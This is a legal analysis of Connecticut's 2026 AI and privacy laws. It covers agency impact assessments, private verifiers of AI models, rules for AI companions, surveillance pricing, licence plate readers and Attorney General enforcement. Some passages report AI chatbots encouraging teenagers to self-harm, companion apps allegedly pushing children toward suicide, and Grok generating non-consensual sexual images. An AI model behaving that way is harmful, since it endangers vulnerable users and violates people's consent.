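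### What section 38 adds to the 2023 rules

In 2016 Connecticut's child welfare agency began using software that compared open cases with past ones that had ended badly and gave each child a risk score. According to News From The States' *AI is used widely, but lawmakers have set few rules*, some agencies that used the software found that it missed urgent cases and flagged less serious ones, and a later study found that it did not improve outcomes for children. Connecticut stopped using it in 2019.

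Lawmakers passed general rules for state agencies' use of AI in 2023. Since February 2024, the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, has required agencies to assess whether an AI system would discriminate unlawfully before putting it into use. Section 38 adds the 60-day wait and the duty to publish these impact assessments.

The standards come from the Office of Policy and Management, the governor's budget and planning office, and the Department of Administrative Services, which handles much of the state's purchasing and IT. The main document is the State of Connecticut's *Policy AI-01 AI Responsible Use Framework* (2024). An agency describes its plans to an AI Board of state officials, which makes recommendations, but the agency remains responsible for assessing the effects. Contracts must require vendors to tell the state if they later add AI to software it already uses. Employees may not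 enter non-public information into chatbots. The state approves particular uses rather than whole products, as the State of Connecticut's *Considering AI for Your Agency?* explains. For example, it approves ChatGPT only for use with publicly available data.

The 2024 policy binds executive agencies but only encourages the legislature, the courts and public universities to adopt it. Section 38 covers all of them, so a university must comply with standards that the policy describes as optional for universities. The act probably makes the standards binding anyway, but the two departments should rewrite that part of the policy.

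### An example: software that flags benefit applications

If the Department of Social Services buys software that flags applications for food benefits as possibly fraudulent, and wants to start using it on April 1, 2027, it must send its impact assessment to the Commissioner of Administrative Services and post it on its own website by January 31. Anyone who wants to follow the state's use of AI therefore has to check each agency's site. The Connecticut General Assembly wrongly states in its analysis of the bill that all these assessments will be posted on the Department of Administrative Services' website.

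A legal aid lawyer would have two months to read the assessment and object. But section 38 does not require the department to invite comments, answer them or delay the launch, and it sets no penalty for failing to post the assessment. It also does not require the department to tell an applicant that software flagged her application. If she lost her benefits, she could appeal and argue that the department had broken section 38, but she would first have to learn that the software had been used.

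The department might argue that the section doesn't cover this software. The act excludes any "cybersecurity tool, data analytics tool or system" where AI is "incidental and not determinative". If that condition applies only to the word "system", every data analytics tool is exempt, arguably including software that searches applications for signs of fraud. Applying the condition to all three terms makes more sense, because lawmakers probably wouldn't have written a rule about public benefits that exempts the software most likely to affect them.

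Software that state employees write probably falls outside the publication rule, which covers only AI that an agency procures, purchases or acquires. The 2023 law still requires an assessment of such software, but the agency can keep the assessment private.

The rule may be stricter than necessary for ordinary office software. An agency that wants an AI tool for making training videos must wait 60 days, as it would for anti-fraud software, unless the tool's AI is incidental. Section 38 requires an assessment for every AI purchase, whereas the state's guidance mentions a detailed questionnaire only for some higher-risk or more complex uses.

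### What the public inventory has shown so far

Connecticut's Department of Administrative Services has had to publish a yearly inventory of AI systems since the end of 2023. The version online in May 2026 lists 28 systems, most of them office tools such as Microsoft Copilot, Grammarly and Canva. The entry for Vyond, a video tool, spells the name three ways, so it may not have been checked closely.

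The inventory has to state whether each system independently makes, informs or materially supports a decision. Only CrowdStrike, which detects cyberattacks, has a "yes". Several of the other answers are hard to accept:

- One system scores students' written answers in English and maths tests. Teachers can override the score.
- Another looks for fraud in claims submitted to the Treasurer's office.
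- A third searches social media for possible misinformation about Connecticut elections. Two people review what it finds before the state decides whether to act.

A person may make the final decision in each case, but a score or flag still informs it. All 28 systems are marked "yes" for an impact assessment, with no date or results given.

Section 37 should fix some of this. Starting with the inventory due by December 31, 2026, each entry must also give the date of the last assessment, the system's known risks to residents, communities and state employees, and whether the system can access information that identifies people. The department must set common definitions, which could make answers about decisions more consistent.

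Lawmakers weakened the inventory in one respect, though. The earlier version of the law, also on FindLaw, required the listed information about every system, while the new version requires it only "to the extent practicable based on available data". An agency that has never looked for a system's risks can therefore report that it knows of none.

### The pilot of private verifiers

Section 33 creates a pilot in which private "independent verification organizations" check whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm. AI companies can choose whether to take part. HB 5222, the later consumer law, replaced section 33 and delayed the pilot to October 1, 2027, so an organisation that wants to apply should use the newer text.

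Under SB 5, an organisation applies to the Department of Consumer Protection and names the risks it will check. For each risk, it proposes a definition of an acceptable level, a way to measure the risk and a target. The department may approve up to five organisations, and it signs an agreement with each that defines the scope of the checks and sets minimum standards. Each organisation must have a procedure for reassessing a verified model if the company later makes a material change to it, such as new training data, and for suspending the verification if necessary.

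A verifier checking how AI companions respond to teenagers at risk of suicide might propose that a companion must respond properly to 95% of indirect hints in its tests. Few products might pass, since the 18 chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested failed in 52% of such cases. With a 60% target, more companies would take part, but the verification would mean much less. The department would have to judge which target was acceptable.

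### Where a verification counts as evidence

Suppose an AI companion passes these checks, and a 16-year-old later injures herself after it encouraged her to. The table shows whether, under SB 5's version of the pilot, the company could use its verification in court in this case and some others.

| Case | Can the company use its verification as evidence? |
|---|---|
| Her parents sue over the injury | Yes, because self-harm is within the verification's scope |
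| A man sues because the companion's advice about medicines made him ill | No, because the verifier did not check medical advice |
| Users sue over leaked conversations | No, because they do not claim personal injury or property damage |
| The Attorney General sues because the companion has no crisis protocol | No |
| A state agency brings its own enforcement case | No |

The third row is a little odd because section 33 lists data privacy among the harms that verifiers may check for, so a company could pay for a privacy check and never be able to use the result in court.

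Even in the parents' case, the verification is only evidence. Section 33 does not require the jury to presume that the company took reasonable care, so the jury could still find for the parents. In state enforcement cases, the section expressly rules out any presumption, inference or defence. Federal courts generally apply their own rules of evidence, so these limits might not hold if the company moved the parents' case to federal court.

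Lawmakers meant to deny this benefit to a company that acted recklessly, misled its verifier or ignored a correction that the verifier required. But they wrote that the whole rule on evidence "shall not apply" to such a company, and that rule also bans using a verification in state enforcement cases. Read literally, the exception would let a company that lied to its verifier try to use the verification against the Attorney General, while an honest company could not. The General Assembly's analysis treats the evidence as inadmissible for such companies, and a court would probably do the same.

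### Arguments for and against private verifiers

Companies would have gained much more from the bill's early April version. It included "safe harbor" programmes for AI users who followed guidelines approved by the Department of Consumer Protection. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, these users would have had some protection from CUTPA and the state's data privacy law, and a chance to correct violations. The final act gives companies no protection from state enforcement.

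California's Senate Bill 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, also relied on private bodies to certify AI models. It would have given developers of certified models legal protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. In Connecticut, the 16-year-old's parents would only have to persuade a jury that the verification was not enough. Connecticut's approach is better for injured people but gives companies less reason to take part.

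The best argument for private verifiers is their expertise. The act gives the Attorney General's office one technology fellow, while an organisation that tests models full-time can employ many specialists and update its tests whenever a new model appears. A pilot with several verifiers would also let the state compare their methods before making any of them compulsory.

Section 33 does not specify who pays for the checks. If the companies do, which seems likely, each has a reason to choose the verifier most likely to pass its model. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose products they rated paid them. Applicants to become verifiers must describe their policies on conflicts of interest. The department can remove a verifier, but only after a model it passed has caused the harm the check was meant to prevent, and only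 if the verifier's methods were to blame.

Low participation is probably the more immediate problem. A company would have to open its model to outsiders, take part publicly and accept corrections in return for evidence that a jury may ignore. Companies that expect good results have the most reason to join, so the pilot could produce impressive figures that provide little information about the worst products.

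SB 5 also required the state to evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, which would be only 15 months after the new start date. An injury lawsuit can easily take longer than that to reach trial, so the evaluators might not see a court use the evidence rule before the evaluation is due.

### The sandbox plan and the AI Academy

Section 3 requires a plan for a regulatory sandbox, in which firms could test products temporarily. From July 1, 2027, the Commissioner of Economic and Community Development must design the sandbox, contact other states about a shared one, and recommend legislation by January 1, 2028. Firms cannot use a sandbox until lawmakers pass that legislation.

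The commissioner must consult the officials in charge of banking, insurance, public health and administrative services. The list omits the Department of Consumer Protection and the Attorney General, who would probably get many of the complaints if a test went wrong.

The Connecticut AI Academy should open sooner, as the Board of Regents for Higher Education must establish it by December 31, 2026, on behalf of Charter Oak State College, the state's online college. It will offer courses for people aged 13 to 20, teachers, workers, small businesses and non-profits, with certificates and badges for those who finish. From January 1, 2027, the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy. That is a sensible time to offer training, but section 17 does not require anyone to check whether the courses help people get jobs.

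### The working group and plans for 2027

Section 18 created a working group on AI policy and required it to meet by August 31, 2026. On Wednesday, September 2, Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) announced that the group had met "this week", so it met either on the deadline or a day or two late. CT-N, the state's public affairs network, filmed at least two later meetings, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group September 14th Meeting* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group November 16th Meeting* (2026).

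The chairs are Maroney, Representative Roland Lemar and Vince Wilczynski of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering. At the first meeting, members agreed to review the state's existing AI laws and decide what to start, stop and continue.

Section 18 reserves six of the 16 voting seats for the AI industry, businesses that use AI, and their associations, and two more for small businesses. Unions, academics, and the Academy of Science and Engineering have two seats each, and the remaining two are open. The section reserves no voting seat for consumer or civil rights groups, although the Attorney General is a non-voting member.

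The group's report is due by February 1, 2027. Among other things, it must:

- propose legislation on general-purpose AI models;
- recommend who should be liable when an AI agent acts for a small business;
- develop proposals for a technology court to hear disputes about AI and data privacy;
- review the laws that create independent verification organisations;
- recommend how to set up a permanent AI advisory council.

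Legislation on general-purpose models could matter most, because the act does little about catastrophic risks from the largest models beyond protecting employees who report those risks. Some of the group's other work duplicates section 16, which requires the science fellows who advise legislative leaders to study risk assessments and test facilities for preventing the misuse of AI. The fellows' report is due a month before the group's.

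No legislator seems to have announced a specific AI bill for 2027 by early December. In May, Lemar said the legislature would keep looking at AI as the technology evolved, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). At the working group's first meeting, Maroney said the goal was to make Connecticut "the leader in responsible AI development". The 2027 session opens in January, before the group's report is due. But Maroney and Lemar also chair the General Law Committee, which will receive the report, so they can start drafting bills without waiting for it.

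## Other Connecticut technology laws that began on October 1, 2026

Nearly 100 Connecticut laws took full or partial effect on October 1, 2026, according to Sharp's *CT laws effective Oct. 1* (2026). Besides SB 5, the most important ones for technology are SB 4, which limits what companies can do with personal data, and a law on cameras that read licence plates.

SB 4 is Public Act 26-64, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026). It amends the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA) and adds separate rules on subjects such as genetic tests. Lawmakers replaced several parts of it almost immediately, as they did section 1 of SB 5.

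| Subject | Where the current rule is | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for security | HB 5222, replacing part of SB 4 | October 1, 2026 |
| Ban on selling precise location data | SB 4 | October 1, 2026 |
| Wider right to have data deleted | SB 4 | October 1, 2026 |
| Genetic samples and results | SB 4 | October 1, 2026 |
| Registration of data brokers | HB 5222, replacing part of SB 4 | January 1, 2027 |
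| Volume of advertisements on streaming services | SB 4, as amended by HB 5222 | July 1, 2027 |
| Prices set with personal data | HB 5563 | July 1, 2027 |

The pricing rules in the last row begin on July 1, 2027, under the enacted text of HB 5563, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Various Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Proposals* (2026). Some sources give earlier dates. The official copy of SB 4 still lists October 2026 for its pricing rules, and the Attorney General's September release includes them among the rights beginning that month, but HB 5222 replaced those rules and HB 5563 then repealed the replacement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time’s the Charm* gives February 1, 2027, but it was published before Lamont signed HB 5563 on June 4.

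### Whom the CTDPA covers

Suppose a grocery chain has 30 stores in Connecticut and 200,000 members in its loyalty app. The chain uses facial recognition at the doors to spot known shoplifters, sets personalised prices in the app, and ranks job applicants with software.

The chain is well above the CTDPA's size threshold. Amendments passed in 2025 lowered the threshold from 100,000 consumers to 35,000 on July 1, 2026, the National Law Review reports. They also extended the law to companies that process any sensitive data, so a small shop that scans faces could be covered too.

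The law generally exempts state and local agencies, universities, non-profits and certain industries that other privacy laws regulate. It also does not protect people acting "in a commercial or employment context", so the chain's cashiers cannot use it against their employer.

The chain may not sell the data of customers aged 13 to 17 or use it for targeted advertising, even with their consent. Targeted advertising means advertising based on what people do on other companies' sites and apps, so the chain could still advertise crisps to a 16-year-old because she bought some through its own app. For children under 13, the chain must follow federal children's privacy law before it processes sensitive data.

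These rules apply if the chain knows a customer's age or wilfully disregards it. SB 5's "reason to believe" standard for AI companions protects more children.

### Facial recognition at the door

Data that identify someone by their face are sensitive, so a company normally needs consent to process them. The CTDPA has an exception for preventing theft, fraud and other security problems. Since October 1, a company that relies on this exception for facial recognition on its premises has had to:

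- match faces only against a database that it alone maintains;
- post a clear sign at each entrance, except entrances for authorised employees only, with a link or QR code to its facial recognition policy;
- include the Attorney General's contact details in that policy.

HB 5222 added that these conditions do not apply if the customer has consented in the course of a commercial transaction. The chain could therefore let customers pay by face scan if they agree to it.

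The database rule will probably make the most difference. The chain may not check shoppers against a watchlist shared with other retailers, so a person falsely accused at one shop should not be flagged at every other shop. It is less clear whether the chain "exclusively" maintains a list if a security contractor stores and updates it.

The policy does not have to explain how people get on or off the list, or how long the chain keeps their facial data. A shopper listed by mistake could ask the chain to correct or delete her data, but the chain might argue that it can refuse because the security exception applies to the whole CTDPA.

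The business lobby CBIA, in *Privacy Law Expansion Has Major Business Implications*, credits lawmakers with improving SB 4 in response to companies' concerns but objects that the law still creates new compliance obligations. For facial recognition, a sign and a web page cost very little, but losing access to a shared watchlist could cost a retailer more if the list would have stopped thefts.

### Personalised prices in the app

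The pricing law will ban retailers and delivery services from "surveillance pricing", which means setting a customised price for a person or group based on personal data the company collected through technology or bought from someone who did.

Suppose the chain normally sells a bag of coffee for $10, but its software predicts that Ana, who buys one every week, would pay $12. From July 1, 2027, the chain can't charge her $12 for that reason. It can still charge her more if delivery to her home costs more or if demand has pushed up the price.

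The chain may also offer personalised discounts to keep customers, attract new ones or win back old ones. This exception could weaken the ban considerably. The chain could raise its advertised price to $12 and send a $2 coupon to everyone except its most loyal coffee buyers. Ana would again pay $12 while others paid $10. The discount must be from a genuine market price, meaning one that the chain has advertised regularly for "a reasonably substantial period of time". That only stops the chain from inventing a high price just for the discount.

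Ana might never learn about the coupons, because a seller can probably keep a coupon for winning back a lapsed customer private. In the enacted text, the requirement to post a discount publicly appears only in the paragraph on loyalty programmes, discounts for broad groups such as students, and offers open to anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, describes all the exceptions as depending on public posting.

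Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Connecticut's surveillance pricing bill into law* asks lawmakers to close this gap by making discounts conditional on public disclosure, and to let customers sue. Publishing the terms would let Ana see what she was missing and would preserve the ordinary coupons that many shoppers like. The best argument for the exception is that a ban on all personalised discounts would end those coupons.

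Even with these gaps, the privacy group EPIC calls the law a great first step and says it has better scope and enforcement than Maryland's earlier law (*Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban*, 2026). Maryland's law covers food retailers and delivery services, while Connecticut's covers retailers of all kinds.

Other businesses, such as hotels, may still use personal data to raise a price. If they advertise or display that price online, they must add the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", or very similar wording, unless the price is only their normal market price. Insurers are exempt, and so are lenders that base their terms on credit reports or other factors that federal credit law permits.

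### Profiling and the job applicants

SB 5 governs the chain's ranking of job applicants. The chain can no longer defend itself by arguing that the software made the decision, and from October 2027 it must give applicants written notice.

The CTDPA goes further by letting the people it protects opt out of profiling when a company uses it for certain automated decisions. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's health, reliability or behaviour. The opt-out covers decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment opportunities or health care. After such a decision, people can, where feasible, question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. If the decision concerned housing, they can also correct the data and have the company decide again.

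This is unlikely to help the chain's applicants, because someone applying for a job is probably acting in an "employment context" and so is not a consumer under the CTDPA. Employment opportunities are on the list, however, and Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) describes SB 4 as adding rules for certain employment-related profiling. An applicant could argue that the list would have no reason to mention employment if applicants were excluded. That argument is reasonable, but she would be unwise to rely on it.

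Grocery prices are not on the list, so this right does not let Ana opt out of the profiling behind her coffee price. She can ask for the data the chain holds about her, including inferences such as "will pay more for coffee", unless the answer would reveal a trade secret.

The two laws also treat bias testing differently. If a customer claims that the chain used her data in a discriminatory way, the CTDPA makes both testing and a lack of testing relevant. In a job applicant's case, SB 5 lets a court consider testing but does not mention a lack of it. A chain that never tested either system would therefore be in a weaker position against a customer than against an applicant.

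The table shows the main law for each practice and where a second one applies.

| What the chain does | Main law | Second law |
|---|---|---|
| Checks faces against its own list of shoplifters | CTDPA | Discrimination law, if its errors disadvantage one racial group |
| Recognises Ana's face and charges her more | Pricing law, from July 2027 | CTDPA, because the security exception does not cover pricing |
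| Charges her more because of her purchases in the app | Pricing law, from July 2027 | CTDPA, which lets her see the data |
| Ranks applicants by their CVs | SB 5 | Discrimination law |
| Ranks applicants partly by their purchases in the app | SB 5 | CTDPA, because hiring is a new use of customer data |

In the last case, the chain would probably need the customers' consent, because few people expect their shopping to affect a job application. Its SB 5 notice would also have to list the app as a data source, and complying with one law would not excuse a breach of the other.

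### Location data and data brokers

Companies could previously sell a person's precise location if the person consented. SB 4 bans these sales, even with consent, when the data locates someone to within 1,750 feet, about a third of a mile. A company can still share location data with a contractor that processes it on the company's behalf, because the law does not count this as a sale.

SB 4 also extends the right to deletion to some public information. People-search websites combine public records, such as addresses and property ownership, into profiles of individuals. Since October 1, people have been able to have these profiles deleted, along with any inferences drawn from them. They can also have public information deleted if a company offers it for sale.

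Connecticut is also creating a register of data brokers, the businesses that sell or license people's personal details. From January 1, 2027, brokers may not sell such data in the state unless they have registered with the Department of Consumer Protection and paid $2,500 for the year. By July 1, 2028, the department must set up a way for people to send one deletion request to all registered brokers, which saves them the time of asking each company separately. From October 1, 2028, brokers must check for requests at least every 45 days.

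Under SB 4's original wording, a broker's first registration expires on December 31 of the year in which the department issues it. A registration issued in December 2026 would therefore expire the day before the deadline, and the broker would have to renew immediately for another $2,500. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research describes HB 5222's replacement as substantially similar, so the problem may remain, and a broker should ask the department about it before paying.

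SB 4 set a maximum penalty of $200 per day for each violation. HB 5222 changed this to $200 per day, per violation, per consumer, which raises the maximum for a violation affecting 10,000 consumers from $200 to $2 million a day.

The grocery chain might itself be a data broker if it sold customers' names and purchases to food manufacturers. The law exempts a business that has or had a contract with the consumer, so the chain is probably exempt when it sells data about members of the loyalty app. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this exemption is less clearly defined than similar ones in Oregon and Vermont.

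### Genetic samples and results

SB 4 gives people who use consumer DNA tests a property right in their samples and results. A testing company must get their express consent before it collects, uses or discloses their genetic data. It needs separate consent to share the data with anyone except its contractors, use the data for another purpose, or keep the sample after the test. Customers can have their data deleted and their samples destroyed.

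SB 4 bars the company from giving genetic data to the customer's employer, to health, life or long-term care insurers, or to marketers, even if the customer consents. This protects people whom an employer or insurer might pressure to agree. None of these rules cover data from which the company has removed identifying details, so it can still share such data for research.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the company's duties, but the property right is in a separate section without that restriction. A customer whose sample the company kept might therefore try to sue under ordinary property law, though the company would argue that lawmakers did not intend this.

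### Licence plate readers

Automated licence plate readers photograph passing vehicles and create searchable records of where and when each one was seen. Lamont signed the new law, SB 397, on May 4, 2026, according to *What Does Connecticut SB397 Mean for ALPR Use Across the State?* (2026) by Flock Safety, which supplies many of the readers to police.

Calls for a law grew out of immigration enforcement. According to CT Mirror, CT Insider found in February that out-of-state agencies had searched Flock data from at least six Connecticut police departments for immigration-related reasons. The Connecticut chapter of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, called for a temporary ban on Flock's cameras.

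Since October 1, Connecticut has allowed public agencies and their contractors to use automated license plate readers only for listed purposes, such as parking enforcement, traffic analysis and security at state buildings. Chen (2026) summarises the rules for the legislature in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*. Police can also check plates against official lists, such as those of missing people. They can search for a particular car in an active criminal investigation if they have reasonable suspicion of an offence, and they must record why.

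If a police camera in New Haven photographs a woman's car on October 10, 2026, the police must generally delete the record within 21 days, by October 31. Until then, whether a request for the record is granted depends on who makes it.

| Who asks | Can the police share the record? |
|---|---|
| Police in Hartford | Yes, for a permitted use |
| Police in Massachusetts, New York or Rhode Island | Yes, if they promise in writing to follow Connecticut's limits, including the ban on immigration use |
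| Police in Texas, or a federal agency | Only with a judge's warrant based on probable cause, or for a possible match in the federal terrorist database |
| The woman herself | Yes, but any co-owner must join the request |
| A journalist | No, but most camera locations and redacted search logs are public |

Agencies also may not use the data to identify people at a protest or to investigate abortions or gender-affirming care that are legal in Connecticut. If a federal agency obtained a judge's warrant in an immigration case, one rule would let the police share the record, but another prohibits them from helping with immigration enforcement. The warrant would probably prevail, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

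The 21-day limit is a compromise between police and privacy groups. An earlier version would have allowed 30 days but required a warrant after the first seven, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) committee report, which also mentions police concerns about keeping the readers useful. The final law has a shorter limit but requires no warrant within it. Police who first hear of a burglary a month later will usually find no records, which is a real drawback. If they start investigating within the limit, though, they can keep the relevant records as evidence. A late amendment lets them do so until the end of any resulting prison sentence, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) bill analysis.

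Privacy groups have better grounds to worry about sharing with neighbouring states, because it relies on written promises. If Connecticut police suspect that another agency has broken its promise, they must tell the state's police standards council, which can order the police to stop sharing data with that agency. By then the agency already has the data, and Connecticut may never learn of the misuse. Unlike most of SB 5, the law lets a driver sue a public agency that breaks these rules and ask the court to stop the violation, though she cannot claim damages from the agency.

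The law covers private companies only if they work for a public agency. The grocery chain could put its own plate readers in its car parks without following the 21-day limit, subject only to the CTDPA's general rules. If the chain gave the images to the police, the limit would apply to the police's copy, because the law covers plate data regardless of how an agency obtained them.

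## How the act is enforced, and Attorney General Tong's approach

Only Attorney General William Tong can sue a business over most of the act's duties. He would usually do so under CUTPA, the state's general consumer protection law, which lets a court stop an illegal practice, order refunds and impose penalties of up to $5,000 per wilful violation. Lawmakers did not reserve enforcement of the rules on social media feeds for the Attorney General, so some users may be able to sue over those as well.

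### What a court can order

Suppose an AI companion app has 20,000 users in Connecticut, 2,000 of whom pay $10 a month. In April 2027, Tong's office learns that the app has never had the crisis protocol that section 5 requires.

The state would first want to investigate. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices* (2026), the Commissioner of Consumer Protection can subpoena documents and witnesses and require a company to answer written questions under oath. These powers belong to the commissioner, not to Tong. But the commissioner must provide investigative support for the Attorney General's CUTPA lawsuits, according to the text that USLegal reproduces.

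In court, Tong would not have to prove that the missing protocol injured the public. The court could order the app's operator to adopt a protocol and return money it had made from the illegal practice. The operator collected $60,000 from paying users between January and March, though it would argue that they got most of what they paid for. The other 18,000 users used the app for free, so they have no payments to recover.

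The court can add a penalty only if the violation was wilful. Under FindLaw's *§ 42-110o. Civil penalties*, it is enough that the company "should have known" it was breaking the law. A company whose app had no protocol would struggle to deny that, but one that had a protocol and misjudged what "clinical best practices" require would have a better defence.

The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $5,000 if the missing protocol is one violation, and $100 million if it is one violation per user. Section 5 forbids an operator to provide a companion "to a user" without a protocol, which supports counting by user. The operator could reply that lawmakers wrote "per consumer" into the penalty for data brokers when they wanted that result, and CUTPA has no such words. A court would be unlikely to impose anything close to $100 million on a small app, but the uncertainty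 gives Tong a strong position in settlement talks.

If the app's operator ignored a court order to adopt a protocol, the penalty could reach $25,000 per violation, according to Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023).

The company behind the app could also settle by signing an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which may include refunds and a payment to the state. Signing is not an admission of a violation, but if the company later broke the assurance's terms, that breach would automatically count as wilful.

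### Who can bring a case

Lawmakers wrote the enforcement clauses separately for each part of the act, and the clauses differ.

| Rules | Who can enforce them | Can an injured person sue over a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions (the HB 5222 rule that replaced section 1) | Attorney General only | No |
| Frontier developers' employees (section 2) | Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1,000 | Unclear |
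| AI companions, all users (section 5) | Attorney General only | No |
| AI companions, minors (section 6) | Attorney General only | Probably not |
| Notices about employment software (sections 8–11) | Attorney General only | No |
| Discrimination using employment software (sections 13–14) | State human rights commission and the courts | Yes, starting with a complaint to the commission |
| Marking AI-generated content (section 15) | Attorney General only | No |
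| AI disclosure with layoff notices (section 26) | Not specified, and no penalty | Unclear |
| Social media feeds for minors (section 39) | Attorney General and Commissioner of Consumer Protection | Probably, if they lost money or property |

For sections 5, 8 to 11 and 15, lawmakers ruled out private lawsuits in three ways. They gave enforcement "solely" to the Attorney General, excluded the part of CUTPA that lets injured people sue, and stated that nothing in these sections creates a private right of action. Section 6 uses the word "solely" but has neither of the other two provisions.

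Davis Wright Tremaine's alert is inconsistent on whether the act allows private lawsuits over the rules for minors. The firm tells businesses in the introduction that it does, but says in its summary of those rules that the Attorney General has exclusive authority. The argument for private lawsuits is that lawmakers included the two extra sentences in section 5 but left them out of section 6, a few pages later, so the omission should be treated as deliberate. The argument against is that "solely" should be read literally. The second argument is stronger. It makes the extra sentences in section 5 unnecessary, but lawmakers often repeat themselves for safety, whereas allowing private lawsuits would leave "solely" with almost no meaning.

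Even if a court allowed lawsuits over section 6, they would be poorly suited to the worst cases. Someone who sues under CUTPA must have suffered a measurable loss of money or property, as the State of Connecticut's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)* explains. A mother who paid $10 a month for an AI companion that acted as her son's girlfriend could claim the subscription fees. If he used a free version, she might have no claim under CUTPA, however badly it affected him.

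Families can still sue under ordinary injury law. Parents brought such cases against Character.AI, a companion app, before the act's rules took effect, alleging that its chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm. In such a case, a family could cite a breach of section 6 as evidence that a company was careless, though the company would object that only the Attorney General may enforce that section.

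Section 39 makes a breach an unfair or deceptive practice but contains none of the three restrictions, so CUTPA's usual rules should apply, including the right to sue. The commissioner could also hold a hearing without going to court, impose a penalty of up to $5,000, and order refunds if the amount involved is below $10,000. The word "solely" probably prevents this for the other CUTPA-based rules in the table.

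Most users still couldn't sue, because they would need to have lost money and most social media is free. The clearest exception would be users who were charged more because of the feed rule, which the act bans. A family charged an extra $3 a month for a teenager's account without a personalised feed would lose $36 a year. Hardly any family would sue alone over that amount, but thousands might try to sue together.

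Lawmakers may not have intended this. Section 39 closely follows a bill from the governor, and the missing restrictions could reflect its separate origin. But a platform making that argument would face fairly clear wording, so it would be safer to plan for private lawsuits from January 2028.

### The optional cure period

Tong may offer the 60-day cure period for the rules on employment software only if he thinks a correction is possible. He can sue immediately without sending the notice of violation that starts the period, so it is not really a right, although Davis Wright Tremaine calls it a "discretionary 60-day right to cure".

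Tong can offer a cure under the act only for breaches that occur by December 31, 2027, three months after the main hiring duties begin. Suppose the hospital from the hiring example ranks its 300 applicants in November 2027 and forgets to tell them. If Tong's notice arrives on December 1, the hospital has until January 30, 2028 to correct the breach. The cutoff depends on when the breach happened, so Tong could still offer a cure for this mistake if he found it in March 2028. He could not offer one under the act if the hospital made the same mistake in January 2028.

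It is unclear how the hospital would correct the breach if it has already hired someone, because applicants should have received their notices before the decision. Tong could accept late notices and a corrected application form, or he could conclude that the breach cannot be cured. The hospital would do better to check its notices in September than to rely on the cure period.

Employers may not lose much when the cure option ends. Tong can still send a warning first, as his office often does, though an informal warning does not oblige him to wait 60 days. His office had issued dozens of violation notices and warning letters in its privacy work by the end of 2025, according to its *Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2026). Operators of AI companions and social media platforms never had a cure period.

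### Tong's record on AI

Tong helped write the act with Lamont and Maroney, according to Governor Ned Lamont's office. In February 2026, Tong's office publicly recommended laws on chatbots, genetic data and data brokers' use of public records, and within four months the legislature had passed all three in SB 5 and SB 4.

But Tong does not think he needs new laws to act against AI companies. On February 25 he published a memorandum on how older civil rights, privacy and antitrust laws, as well as CUTPA, apply to AI. *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions tenant screening, lending, insurance claims and hiring as uses that these laws may cover. *Old Laws New Tricks* (Privacy World, 2026), a blog post for businesses, treats the memorandum as a hint about his enforcement priorities.

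One of its demands could be hard to meet. Charfoos and Reed (2026), in *Old Dog, New Tricks*, point out that businesses must honour a customer's request to delete personal data even if the data is now part of an AI system. Removing the data's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database, and may mean training the model again. A company can avoid that cost by keeping personal data out of training.

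Most of Tong's public action on AI has concerned chatbots and sexual images, and he has usually worked with other states:

- In December 2025 he and other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI's owner. They asked for safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings, and wanted commitments by January 16, 2026. The deaths they cited included those of a 56-year-old Connecticut man and his 83-year-old mother in a murder-suicide (Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025)).
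- In January 2026 he led 35 attorneys general in demanding that xAI stop its chatbot Grok from creating sexual images of people without their consent (Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026)).
- In February his office disclosed that it was investigating messaging, gaming and chatbot companies over the safety of children and teenagers. It did not name them.

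A letter does not oblige a company to do anything, but a company that has received a detailed warning from the Attorney General will find it harder to argue in a later case that it could not have known its conduct was illegal.

The Connecticut Attorney General's September 2026 release also focuses on chatbots and children. In it, Tong accused the big technology companies of being "reckless and potentially catastrophic" and promised to respond "through legislation and litigation". The release doesn't mention the duties of companies that make image generators. That omission doesn't excuse them from complying with the law, but operators of AI companions look much more likely to face the first case.

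### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Tong used the companion rules in a court dispute before they took effect. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026 and asked the court to let it sell its assets. The court approved the rules for an auction on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

The assets include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The company had promised in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for protecting the data, but the company's 48-page draft contract included none of them, as Rijo reported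 in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

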